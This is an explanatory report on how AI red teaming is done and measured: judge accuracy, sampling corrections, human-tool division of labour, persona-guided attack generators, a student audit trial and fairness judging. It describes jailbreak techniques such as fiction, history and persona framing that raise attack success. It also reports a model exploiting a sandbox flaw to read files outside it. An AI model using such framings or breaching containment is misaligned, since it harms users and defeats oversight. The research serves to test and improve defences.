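Some automated judges miss almost all compliant answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight models sorted the same answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Of 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B, a stronger model used as a reference labelled 128 as compliance, while Llama 3.1 8B labelled none. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were refusals. A judge that called every answer a refusal would have agreed with the reference on about 72%.

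Four general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from four different companies, tended to class compliant answers as evasions, especially when the attack had presented the request as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 answers, the share that the eight judges classed as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

Model size does not fully explain the results, since one fairly small model that reasons before answering did well. Small models trained specifically as judges may also avoid the problem, but Bin Safi did not test them. Even the reference model may have been too lenient. Compliance on the second set was 27.1% by human labels and 16.5% by the reference model's labels on the same answers, though weighting reduced the effective sample size to only about 59 answers.

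Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers the judge put in each category. This takes no extra work, and a count of zero in one category beside 180 evasions is a clear sign that somebody should read the evasions.

### What explains the spread

Automated judges do best when they can check for an observable outcome. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack on an AI agent as successful only if the agent's actions had a specified effect, so reading a malicious instruction doesn't count. Its two judges agreed with human checks 94% and 98% of the time. All the errors were false alarms, but the samples were too small to rule out missed harms.

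No judge is necessary when software can verify the outcome. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses mechanical checks first and a judge only for the cases they don't settle. The garden shop could do the same. Its payment records show whether the chatbot issued a refund it should not have, but somebody has to read the conversation to decide whether the chatbot misled the customer.

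Much of the remaining difference in reported accuracy comes from which answers were sampled. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for its judge on 100 answers, but these were clear cases on which three people almost always agreed. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed with each other on only 76% of 288 answers, and the judge agreed with each of them on 81% to 82%. The lower figure doesn't show that the judge was worse, because the answers may have been harder to classify. A later section discusses whether such disagreements are mistakes or legitimate differences of opinion.

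Studies also define harm differently. Liang and colleagues had a judge score answers from 0 to 5 and counted anything above 0 as unsafe, so the judge only had to separate explicit refusals from everything else. Timm and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, usable guidance, which is much harder to recognise.

Even a small decision about how to classify answers can change the results. In Bin Safi's study, some answers to requests about stealing card data explained how to protect it instead. Counting these answers as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of answers that were not refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

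A judge may also be lenient towards a related model. In a subset of 150 answers from three models, Said and Sani's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. The two judges gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same rating. If each model contributed 50 answers, the difference for Gemini 3 Pro is only four answers, so this is weak evidence of favouritism.

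### Correcting a success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic connects the rate it reports to the true one:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge's detection rate is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it flags.

The error in a measured attack success rate depends on the true rate, so a single margin can be misleading. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge flags 12% of harmless answers and misses 15% of harmful ones, and gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for its success rates. With this judge, the measured rate would be 12% if no attack had worked and 85% if every attack had. The margin holds only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

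*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a pass mark. Suppose a company tolerates harmful answers 1% of the time and uses a judge with *ATTCK-R*'s error rates. The judge should then flag no more than 12.7% of answers, but it would flag 12% even if none were harmful. A small error in the estimated false-alarm rate would exceed this 0.7-point difference, so this judge is too inaccurate to test for rare harm.

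Error rates from another study are a poor substitute for checking the judge on the test itself. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers as harmful, or 30%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimated true rate of 19% with Lin and colleagues' error rates, 23% with Said and Sani's, and 37% with Timm and colleagues'.

The team can avoid this problem by having people read a sample from each group. Suppose they read 100 of the 300 flagged answers and confirm 40 as harmful, then read 100 of the 700 passed answers and find three harms:

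- Flagged answers: 300 × 40/100 = 120 harmful answers
- Passed answers: 700 × 3/100 = 21 harmful answers
- Total: 120 + 21 = 141 harmful answers, or 14.1%

The judge's figure of 30% was about twice the estimate. A team that sampled only the flagged answers would have estimated 12% and missed about one in seven harmful answers.

Relative to its size, the second term is much less certain than the first. With 95% confidence, the flagged group contains between about 91 and 151 harmful answers, and the passed group between about 4 and 60. Combining the two gives a true rate of roughly 11% to 19%. Even if the second sample had contained no harms, the 3/*n* rule described earlier would have allowed for up to about 21 missed harms.

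### How many answers people should read

The uncertainty in each group grows with its size and with how mixed its answers are. For a fixed number of human labels, the estimate is most precise when the team divides them in proportion to

group size × √(*h* × (1 − *h*))

where *h* is the share of harmful answers in the group. In the example this gives 300 × 0.49 = 147 for the flagged answers and 700 × 0.17 = 119 for the passed ones. A team with 200 labels should therefore use about 110 on flagged answers and 90 on passed ones, close to the even split above.

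The balance changes when flags are rare. Suppose the judge flags 300 answers out of 10,000 and the two samples give the same results as before. Applying the 3% to the 9,700 passed answers implies 291 missed harms, more than twice the 120 among the flagged answers. With only 100 labels from the passed group, the number of missed harms could be from about 60 to 830. The rule would put 92% of the labels on answers that the judge passed. Many teams instead read only the flagged answers, because they expect to find harmful answers there.

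The team will not know *h* in advance, so it can label perhaps 50 answers from each group and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the groups. If none of the first 50 passed answers is harmful, the team should assume a small rate such as 1%, because the formula would otherwise assign that group no more labels. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need to label about 300 passed answers and find no harmful ones to show that the rate is below 1%.

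Measuring the judge's detection rate takes even more reading. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known violations are enough to estimate that rate to within about 8.5 percentage points if the true rate is around 85%. When violations are rare, finding 100 of them may be the main difficulty. If 3% of the answers the judge passed were harmful, people would have to read over 3,000 passed answers to find 100 harmful ones.

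*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels also carry over into any estimate of a judge's accuracy. In the example, the estimate of 21 missed harms rests on three answers, and it would fall to seven if a reader had wrongly labelled two of them harmful. A second person should read every passed answer that the first reader labelled harmful. Both should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdict, because people tend to accept a machine's judgement.

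When an attack counts as successful if at least one of many attempts worked, one flag is often too little evidence. If people confirm 22% of flags, as in Schwinn and colleagues' sample, a request with a single flagged answer has a 22% chance of being a real success. With 12 flagged answers, the chance would be about 95% if the judge's errors were independent. They usually aren't, because a judge that misclassifies one answer will probably misclassify similar ones. It is therefore safer for a person to read the flagged answers until one proves harmful.

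A team that wants to compare attacks or targets needs a separate sample of human-checked flags for each. If people confirm 80% of the flags for one attack and 20% for another, a pooled correction of 50% would halve both success rates and leave the ranking unchanged, even if the second attack was ahead only because of false alarms.

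## How can manual and automated testing be combined, and does the combination work?

People using automated tools can produce more successful attacks than people without them, but there is little evidence so far that they uncover more kinds of harm. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students test a shopping assistant with and without AI help. With help, the average share of a student's messages that counted as successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students did not test for significantly more types of failure, and the size of the gain is uncertain because of how the researchers counted successes.

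The result of a combination also depends on who does what. Teams divide the work in at least five ways.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Strength | Main cost | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find, tools multiply | Shows how far a real failure extends | Skilled time for the first find | Failures unlike any that people found |
| Tools sweep, people examine | Finds rare failures | Reading large numbers of answers | Harmful answers that the judge passes |
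| People steer tools | Brings local or expert knowledge to many tests | Writing instructions and checking the results | Whatever the instructions leave out or the model turns into a stereotype |
| Tools assist people | Gives beginners ideas and speeds up reports | The tester's time, and a risk of uncritical acceptance | Attacks the tool doesn't suggest and faults it doesn't flag |
| Both work independently | Neither side influences the other | Two complete exercises, plus matching the finds | Harms missing from both lists |

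*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack against three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of five models then rechecked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. This should reduce false alarms, but the five models may share mistakes. People would also still have to read a sample of the answers that the first judge passed as harmless.

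Running manual and automated testing independently costs the most, but it lets a team compare the two sets of findings and roughly estimate what both missed. It can also show what each method adds, as Zhang and colleagues' trial did for GPT-5.4 mini.

Combining manual and automated testing does not always work better than using one alone. On Crucible, users who combined them succeeded less often than users who only automated, but users chose their own methods, so the difference may not be due to the methods themselves.

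### From one find to a permanent test

Park and colleagues gave their attack generator a prompt in which a customer wants to heat a windowless garage with a propane heater. The following invented example adapts that prompt to show how people and tools can take turns.

Someone testing the garden shop's chatbot, who grows seedlings at home, asks which patio heater would keep a closed greenhouse warm while they work in it. The chatbot recommends a gas heater and doesn't mention carbon monoxide. The tester had only meant to check the product advice, but knows from experience that greenhouses have little ventilation in winter.

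The tester then writes a criterion: the chatbot fails if it recommends a fuel-burning product for an enclosed space without warning against using it there. This covers more than greenhouses, so a tool can look for the same fault elsewhere. An attacker model writes variants with other products (charcoal barbecues, petrol generators) and other places (tents, sheds, garages). Some are in other languages, and in some the customer mentions the tent two messages before asking about the barbecue. A person removes the variants that aren't dangerous, such as those about electric heaters, which leaves 400.

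An automated judge flags 80 of the 400 answers. People read 40 of the flagged answers and confirm 30. They also read 80 of the 320 answers that the judge passed, and find two failures:

- Flagged answers: 80 × 30/40 = 60 failures
- Passed answers: 320 × 2/80 = 8 failures
- Total: 68 failures, or 17% of the variants

The estimate of eight is very uncertain, since two failures in 80 are consistent with anything from about 1 to 28 in the whole group. The two answers still reveal a problem with the judge. In both conversations the customer mentioned the tent early on, but the judge had read only the last exchange. The team therefore corrects the judge as well as the chatbot.

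The developers see half of the 32 confirmed failures while they work on a fix. The other half stays hidden until they finish, because a fix that only recognises the word "greenhouse" might pass the examples they have seen. The team also adds 20 harmless requests, such as one for a heater to use on an open patio, because a chatbot that refused to discuss heaters at all would pass every dangerous case but be useless to the shop's customers.

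These 52 conversations become a regression test, which the team reruns after each change to check that old faults have not returned. Each conversation is run several times because the chatbot's answers vary. The team keeps the full conversations, the criterion, the reason for each verdict, and the versions of the chatbot and the judge. If the number of failures later falls from five to zero, these records help the team check whether the chatbot improved or somebody replaced the judge.

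Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix "to reproduce the same conditions", and another described a cycle of testing, fixing, rerunning and comparing. The practitioners also wanted to know when the attack generator's methods had last been updated, because an old set of attacks can make a system look safer than it is.

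The shop's test protects it against one known fault and similar ones. The test exists only because someone who knew about greenhouses tried the chatbot, and rerunning it will not show whether the chatbot gives bad advice on unrelated subjects, such as mixing cleaning products.

### What developers do

OpenAI's 2024 exercises with outside testers, described earlier, similarly produced findings that staff could check for quality and then reuse in automated evaluations of later models. For the o1 models, the outside testers covered resistance to jailbreaks, requests for help in planning real-world attacks, the natural sciences, and AI research and development. OpenAI said at the time that it used manual, automated and mixed methods.

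Developers still used both people and automated tools in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its results on biological and chemical risks on both human-run and automated evaluations. Paid crowd workers also take part in adversarial testing. The company ran most of its tests in-house, but it also gave outside evaluators several versions of the model, such as versions with and without its training to avoid harm.

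The card reports that an external testing partner unexpectedly saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The card also shows the limits of testing without people. In an automated test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaigns targeted simulated people.

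Earlier cards from the same year show a similar mix. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined expert red teaming and automated evaluations with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff and outsiders attack the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has also run a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for attacks that work, alongside tests with adaptive attackers.

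In July 2026, Microsoft announced gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields (*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). The company says that finding many of the most serious failures requires knowledge that no internal team fully has. One lab, at the University of Washington, received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't have to test Microsoft's products or deliver findings. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes separate work with the US government on adversarial tests that are more systematic and easier to repeat.

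Commercial testers combine manual and automated methods within a single exercise. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes a test in which people wrote 1,849 prompts and a model judged the answers. Of the six models tested, the most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts, and the two least permissive did so for less than 1%. When the target is an agent that writes and runs code, Scale has security experts judge whether the result is dangerous. Scale sells this service, but the division of work makes sense because a model can sort thousands of short answers more easily than it can establish that a program would work as a weapon.

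Large human workforces also create a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the usual blocking of biological weapons content. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off logging, and outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of those vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough to get this access. A company that adds testers to gain more perspectives therefore also has to vet them, limit their access and record what they do.

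This shows that leading developers consider both human testers and automated tools worth paying for. It is weak evidence about which mix works best, because developers rarely test the same release again without one of the methods.

### Steering a tool with personas

People can guide an automated attacker by describing who is supposed to be asking. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) add such descriptions, called personas, to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites harmful requests using lists of risk categories and attack styles. A persona might describe a political strategist's skills and motives, or a yoga instructor's home town, religion and level of wealth.

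The researchers either wrote the personas themselves or had a model generate them during the search. In the automatic version, a model generates a new persona for a request, and a judge scores how well the new and current personas suit that request. The software keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie.

They tested the method on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, starting from up to 150 HarmBench requests. The table shows averages across the six models. The success rate is the share of attacks that drew an answer GPT-4o judged unsafe, and a higher diversity score means the attacks repeat fewer of the same words.

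| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated expert personas gave the best balance, with 46% more success than the baseline and slightly more variety. Generated personas of ordinary users produced the most varied attacks but hardly more successes. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's stated motives make attacks more effective, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied.

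The historical revisionist persona may have done best mainly because it made the attacker repeat a technique that already worked. The persona moves a harmful request into an earlier era, and the words most typical of RainbowPlus's successful attacks without personas were also about history.

The diversity score counts repeated words, so it can't show whether the attacks revealed new kinds of harm. All the attacks started from HarmBench's list, and GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. The results are good evidence that personas change how an attacker asks, but not that a simulated yoga instructor would notice what a real one would.

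Deng and colleagues then gave 11 practitioners an interface for writing their own personas. They first rewrote harmful requests by hand for about 10 minutes, then spent 10 minutes with RainbowPlus-style categories, and then 30 minutes with personas. Everyone followed this order, so practice could explain part of any improvement in the last session.

All the participants edited the machine's prompts, and those who edited more tended to have more successes (correlation 0.79, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.94). Those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that working further on the prompts is more productive than writing extra personas. They may be right, but editing a prompt also gives a tester another try, and writing a new persona leaves less time for attacks. The data may also contain an error. The paper cites P03 as a participant with many personas and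 no successes, but elsewhere describes an edited prompt with which P03 broke the model. With only 11 participants, one wrong count can noticeably change a correlation.

The participants' comments are more informative than the correlations. Several found the tool's suggestions useful even when they didn't follow them. For example, a suggestion that drew on a persona's technical skills led one participant to devise a different attack, about a researcher under pressure to finish work without technical support, and it succeeded.

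One participant noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it. This matters when testing how a system treats that group. If the garden shop wants to know how its chatbot serves recent immigrants, a persona can draft the first questions, but recent immigrants should correct them. Deng and colleagues recommend that people from the community review high-stakes personas or, preferably, help write them. They also recommend describing a persona's circumstances, such as night shifts or caring for a parent, instead of supposed traits of a group.

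### The burden on testers

Protecting testers is another reason to automate. People who red team a model read disturbing answers and often have to invent disturbing requests. Deng and colleagues warned their participants about this and let them pause or stop at any time. Anthropic requires the platforms that supply its crowd workers to follow its wellness standards.

Invented personas may make harmful requests easier to write. Most of the 11 practitioners wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and they were more reluctant to escalate harmful requests in that voice than in an invented character's. One explained that writing "I" felt too close. Deng and colleagues see a trade-off, because an invented character gives the tester more emotional distance but may move the test further from what real users experience. They did not measure distress, so the benefit to testers is plausible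 but rests on a few comments.

Automation reduces the work of writing attacks more than the work of reading answers. Suppose a tester who writes attacks by hand gets five harmful answers and many refusals from 100 messages. If an automated sweep writes the attacks instead, a reviewer who reads 100 flagged answers might see 40 harmful ones. Automation may therefore reduce the number of people involved but make the work worse for those who remain, because more of what they read is harmful.

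A team that automates to protect its testers should therefore limit how many flagged answers each person reads in a day and mix them with answers that the judge passed, some of which people need to read anyway. Software can also group similar answers and show only a few from each group, so that no one has to read many near-copies of the same cruel reply.

### A trial of AI help with 71 students

Park and colleagues built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), in which three AI helpers support a person testing a shopping assistant. A scenario generator suggests three messages to send, each using a different attack strategy. When the conversation ends, a detector reads it and reports a possible failure, with its type and severity. A report generator then drafts three or four sentences for the tester to edit and submit. The tester decides what to send, whether a failure occurred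 and what goes in the report.

The students came from one course at a US university, and most had never done red teaming. Each had 12 minutes with the helpers and 12 minutes without them to find as many failures as they could. About half had the helpers first, so practice should not favour either condition.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 51 |
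| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The students recorded one success for every 77 minutes of work without help and one for every 17 minutes with it. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 had no successes either way.

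The increases in strategies and product categories were statistically significant, but the increase in failure types was not. As a group, the students had already tried every strategy and targeted every failure type without help. The helpers therefore widened the range of individual students without adding to what the class covered as a whole.

Even the gain in strategies is less impressive than it looks. The scenario generator was instructed to use a different strategy for each of its three suggestions, so students who used several suggestions would almost certainly cover more strategies. Students with help also sent more messages. Dividing the averages gives about 0.72 strategies per message without help and 0.76 with it.

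Twenty-four students said the generator helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, but six said its examples limited their own ideas. One began to write prompts "that followed a similar style" after using a few of the generator's. Twenty-one students used none of the generator's suggestions, and 33 used only its suggestions.

Messages from the generator succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the students' own messages in the same condition, a difference that could be due to chance. Without help, the students' own messages had succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Park and colleagues think students may have learned from the suggestions. But the detector also examined the conversations that students had started with their own messages, so the students may have written better attacks or become more willing to call an answer a failure.

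### What counted as a success

The trial can't separate these explanations because nobody independently judged the shopping assistant's answers. An attack counted as successful if the student concluded that it was. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracted that conclusion from the student's reflection and final report.

This is a problem in the condition with help, where students submitted 150 of 160 machine-drafted reports unedited. The report generator had received the detector's verdict before it wrote them. GPT-5.2 had instructions to look for the student's own words, but a machine had written all the words in those 150 reports. Without help, students wrote the reports themselves.

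The counts are also inconsistent. The detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 messages sent with help. Students appeared to agree with nearly all of these flags, entering the same type of failure on 264. Yet only 51 messages counted as successful attacks, so at least 224 flagged messages were not recorded as successes.

The mismatch is clearer in the unedited reports. The detector left only 35 messages unflagged, so even if each had its own unedited report, at least 115 of the 150 unedited reports would concern a flagged message, which is more than twice the number of successes.

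The detector may have raised too many false alarms, as some students complained. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, people confirmed only 22% of another judge's flags, and students here confirmed at most 19%. On this reading, students rejected most of the flags in their reflections but didn't bother to change the failure type or the draft. They would then have been less deferential than the 96% agreement suggests, because the failure types and drafts they left unchanged didn't reflect their judgement.

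Students may also have used the labels to describe what they were testing for instead of what happened. They rated 133 messages as high or critical severity with the detector's help, although only 51 attacks succeeded. Without the detector, they gave 35 such ratings and recorded 11 successes. GPT-5.2 may also have misread some of the conclusions.

If the students were right to reject the flags, the detector was wrong most of the time and the 14.2% success rate may be about right. If the flags were mostly correct, the assistant failed far more often than that. A manager looking at the same 310 messages could report a failure rate of 89% based on the flags, 43% based on the severity ratings or 16% based on the verdicts.

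Park and colleagues acknowledge that students may have judged differently in the two conditions, and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition each came from. There are only 558 messages, so this would be manageable, and it would settle most of the uncertainty.

The trial can't show which of the three helpers mattered, because the students used them all together. The helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may share blind spots. Twelve minutes is also very short. An experienced tester with a week to work might gain much less from suggestions, or might use them better.

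### Remedies for automation bias

The unedited reports may be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. But the students may also have left drafts unedited because they were already correct, or because polishing them would have done little to help find as many failures as possible in 12 minutes. One student did admit to not having "spent much time actually thinking about it" when working with the AI.

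The most direct remedy is for people to record their own verdict before they see the tool's. Park and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos finding that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. Oathout and colleagues use the same principle against a different bias. Their graders rate how harmful a request is before reading the answer because, they argue, a dangerous answer makes the request look more malicious and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They give no measurements of the effect.

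Reviewers take longer when they judge answers before seeing the tool's verdict, since they have to read everything without guidance. A team could require this for a random sample of answers and use the sample to measure how much seeing the verdict biases reviewers. Suppose reviewers agree with the tool on 96% of answers when they see its verdict first, but on only 80% when they judge first. The 16-point gap is an estimate of the tool's influence. About 60 answers in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size.

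A team can measure how often reviewers catch the tool's mistakes by planting cases in which it knows the tool's verdict is wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct. A few cases give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%, while 60 of 100 would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. The planted mistakes also have to be as subtle as real ones, because reviewers who notice that a polite refusal is labelled "critical" may still miss a friendly answer that misstates the returns policy.

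Tracking overrides, the cases in which people change the tool's output, takes less work because the software can do it automatically. HAAC stored each draft next to the submitted report, so Park and colleagues could see that students changed only 6% of the drafts. Interpreting that figure requires an independent reader to check how many drafts were wrong. If 6% were wrong, the students may have corrected every one, but if 20% were wrong, they corrected less than a third.

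The team also has to track how often testers override the detector on whether an answer was a failure. In HAAC, the detector and the students almost always recorded the same failure type, although most of the flagged attacks did not count as successes. An override rate based on failure types would have hidden that. The first question on the form should be whether the answer was a failure, with no default, and testers should enter the type and severity only if they say yes.

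Changing the kind of help people get may work better than checking their work afterwards. Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that does part of the thinking for them. HAAC's suggestions were material to think about, and many students ignored them or wrote their own messages as well. Students mostly left the detector's verdicts and the drafts unchanged, and these did part of the thinking for them. A detector could instead highlight the sentences that mention the gas heater and the closed greenhouse, and leave the conclusion to the tester.

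Park and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, so the case for using them in red teaming rests on reasoning and on research into other kinds of decisions. Recording a verdict first has the best support, and it also produces the independent labels a team needs to check its automated judge.

### A rule for dividing the work

A tool can take over a task if somebody will catch its mistakes later. People should keep the tasks that nobody checks afterwards.

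Tools are well suited to writing variants of a prompt, because a poor variant only wastes a query. People should choose which harms to test, because no later step will reveal that one is missing. They can ask a model to suggest additions, but they should draw up their own list first and decide what goes into the final one.

Suggestions to testers need more care. A bad suggestion does little harm in itself, but it can keep a tester from having an idea of their own, and nobody will notice the loss. Testers should therefore start without suggestions and use them when they run out of ideas.

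A tool can score all the answers first, provided that people read samples of both the answers it flagged and the ones it passed. Because these people are checking the tool, they should judge each answer before they see the tool's verdict. The tool can fill in the parts of a report that are easy to verify, such as the conversation and the version numbers, while a person explains why the answer is a failure. Software can rerun the regression tests, but people need to review any result that changes.

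In the greenhouse example, people would find the fault, write the criterion, remove the harmless variants and read 120 of the 400 answers. Tools would write the variants, score all the answers and rerun the 52 conversations after every update.

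## Who should judge fairness and bias, and what should be done when judges disagree?

Software can measure whether a system treats two groups differently, but people have to decide whether the difference is unfair. When an answer may demean a group, members of that group should be among the judges, because they tend to notice things others miss. If the judges disagree, the team should look at their reasons before it counts their votes.

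### Three kinds of bias

In statistics, bias means a systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) considers this definition too narrow for AI, because bias also comes from institutions and from the people who build and use a system. Its examples include unfair judgements of job applicants, systems that misperceive someone's identity, and online content that stigmatises people for their race, age or gender.

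Testers benefit from separating three kinds of bias. The first is unequal decisions, which would occur if the garden shop's software for screening seasonal job applications rejected people with certain names more often. The second is unequal quality of service, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that gives fuller help to customers who write in polished English. The third is demeaning portrayals, such as a joke about Mexican gardeners that the chatbot writes when asked for a funny leaf-blower advert.

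Testers can detect the first two by comparing how the system treats different people. A demeaning portrayal can occur in a single answer, with nothing to compare it to, so somebody has to read and judge it.

### What a paired test can show

In a paired test of a hiring screening tool, software submits each application twice, changing only the name. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 applications under one set of names and 45 under the other. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75. This is below the US four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

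The ratio alone doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance. The likelihood of a chance result depends on the pairs in which the two names got different results. If the tool favoured the first name in 20 pairs and the second in 5, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time if names made no difference. If the numbers were 40 and 25, the selection rates would still be 60% and 45%, but the probability would be about 8%.

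The four-fifths guideline is also lenient for a paired test. It was designed for real applicants, who differ in many ways. Here the paired applications differ only in the names, so even a ratio of 0.9 would show that names affected decisions, provided there were enough pairs to rule out chance. US courts use the term disparate treatment for treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact can come from a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than another.

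The same method works for quality of service. Software can ask the chatbot each question once in polished English and once in halting English, and a judge can score how complete the replies are. The judge should not see the customer's wording, because the judge may have the same bias as the chatbot.

### What the numbers cannot settle

People have to choose which groups to compare. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology described New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires audits for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A test that varies only names would also miss disability discrimination, because a name rarely reveals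 a disability.

People also have to decide whether a difference is justified. If the shop requires weekend work, it will turn away more applicants who observe a Sabbath. To judge whether that is justified, people need to understand the law and whether the business could fill its shifts another way. Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2022 that US regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias.

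Reasonable measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in A and 40 in B. The table compares two ways of hiring that both take qualified applicants first.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Qualified applicants selected, A | Qualified applicants selected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone who is qualified | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
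| Select 50 from each group | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 83% | 100% |

The first rule gives every qualified person the same chance, but group B's selection rate is less than four-fifths of group A's. The second rule selects both groups at equal rates, but it turns away ten qualified people from group A and hires ten unqualified people from group B. Selecting 60 people from each group would equalise both the selection rates and qualified people's chances, but a third of those selected from group B would be unqualified, while no unqualified applicant from group A would be selected.

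Software can calculate all of these figures, but people have to choose between the rules. They also have to ask whether "qualified" is a fair label, since requiring previous experience may perpetuate earlier discrimination.

### How STAR matched judges to the people affected

Demeaning portrayals need human judges, so it matters who the judges are. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for choosing them. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model, and 286 people judged the results. Many participants did both but never judged their own conversations.

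Software generated the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template. The instructions specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The red teamer chose the topic. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The conversations averaged about 16 turns.

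Two people then judged whether the model had broken the rule. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, the judges normally belonged to that group, a practice called demographic matching. Each judge chose one of four ratings, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained the choice.

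If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, Weidinger and colleagues had a third person, an arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations and give another rating. They matched arbitrators in the same way as the first two judges and kept all three ratings.

To test whether matching mattered, the researchers had people from outside each targeted group judge about half of the attacks on that group.

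| | Members of the targeted group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who said the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 40% |
| Judges who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
| Judges who said it broke the rule, both rules combined | 45% | 38% |
| Red teamers who got the model to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant on its own. The combined difference is also significant, but the 38% figure is odd because a combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts. It should be 40% or 41%, which would make the combined gap about four or five points, unless it includes ratings that the separate figures leave out. One passage in the paper gives 30%, which matches none of its tables.

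The comparison is also largely indirect, because judges from inside and outside the group mostly judged different conversations. Only 17% of these conversations had judges from both.

The judges' explanations show that matching judges to the targeted group changed what they noticed as well as how strict they were. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often accepted a disclaimer as enough, but were also more likely to blame the model for failing to challenge a user's offensive remark.

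None of this shows which judges were right, because there is no independent answer to check them against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to say whether it is an insult. This is a reasonable moral argument, but it would hold even without the ten-point gap.

The generated instructions also combined race and gender systematically, so the researchers could see that the model produced hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-white women more often than its separate results for race and gender would predict. Open-ended testing would probably have produced too few conversations about each combination to reveal this.

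### Red-team themes and real complaints

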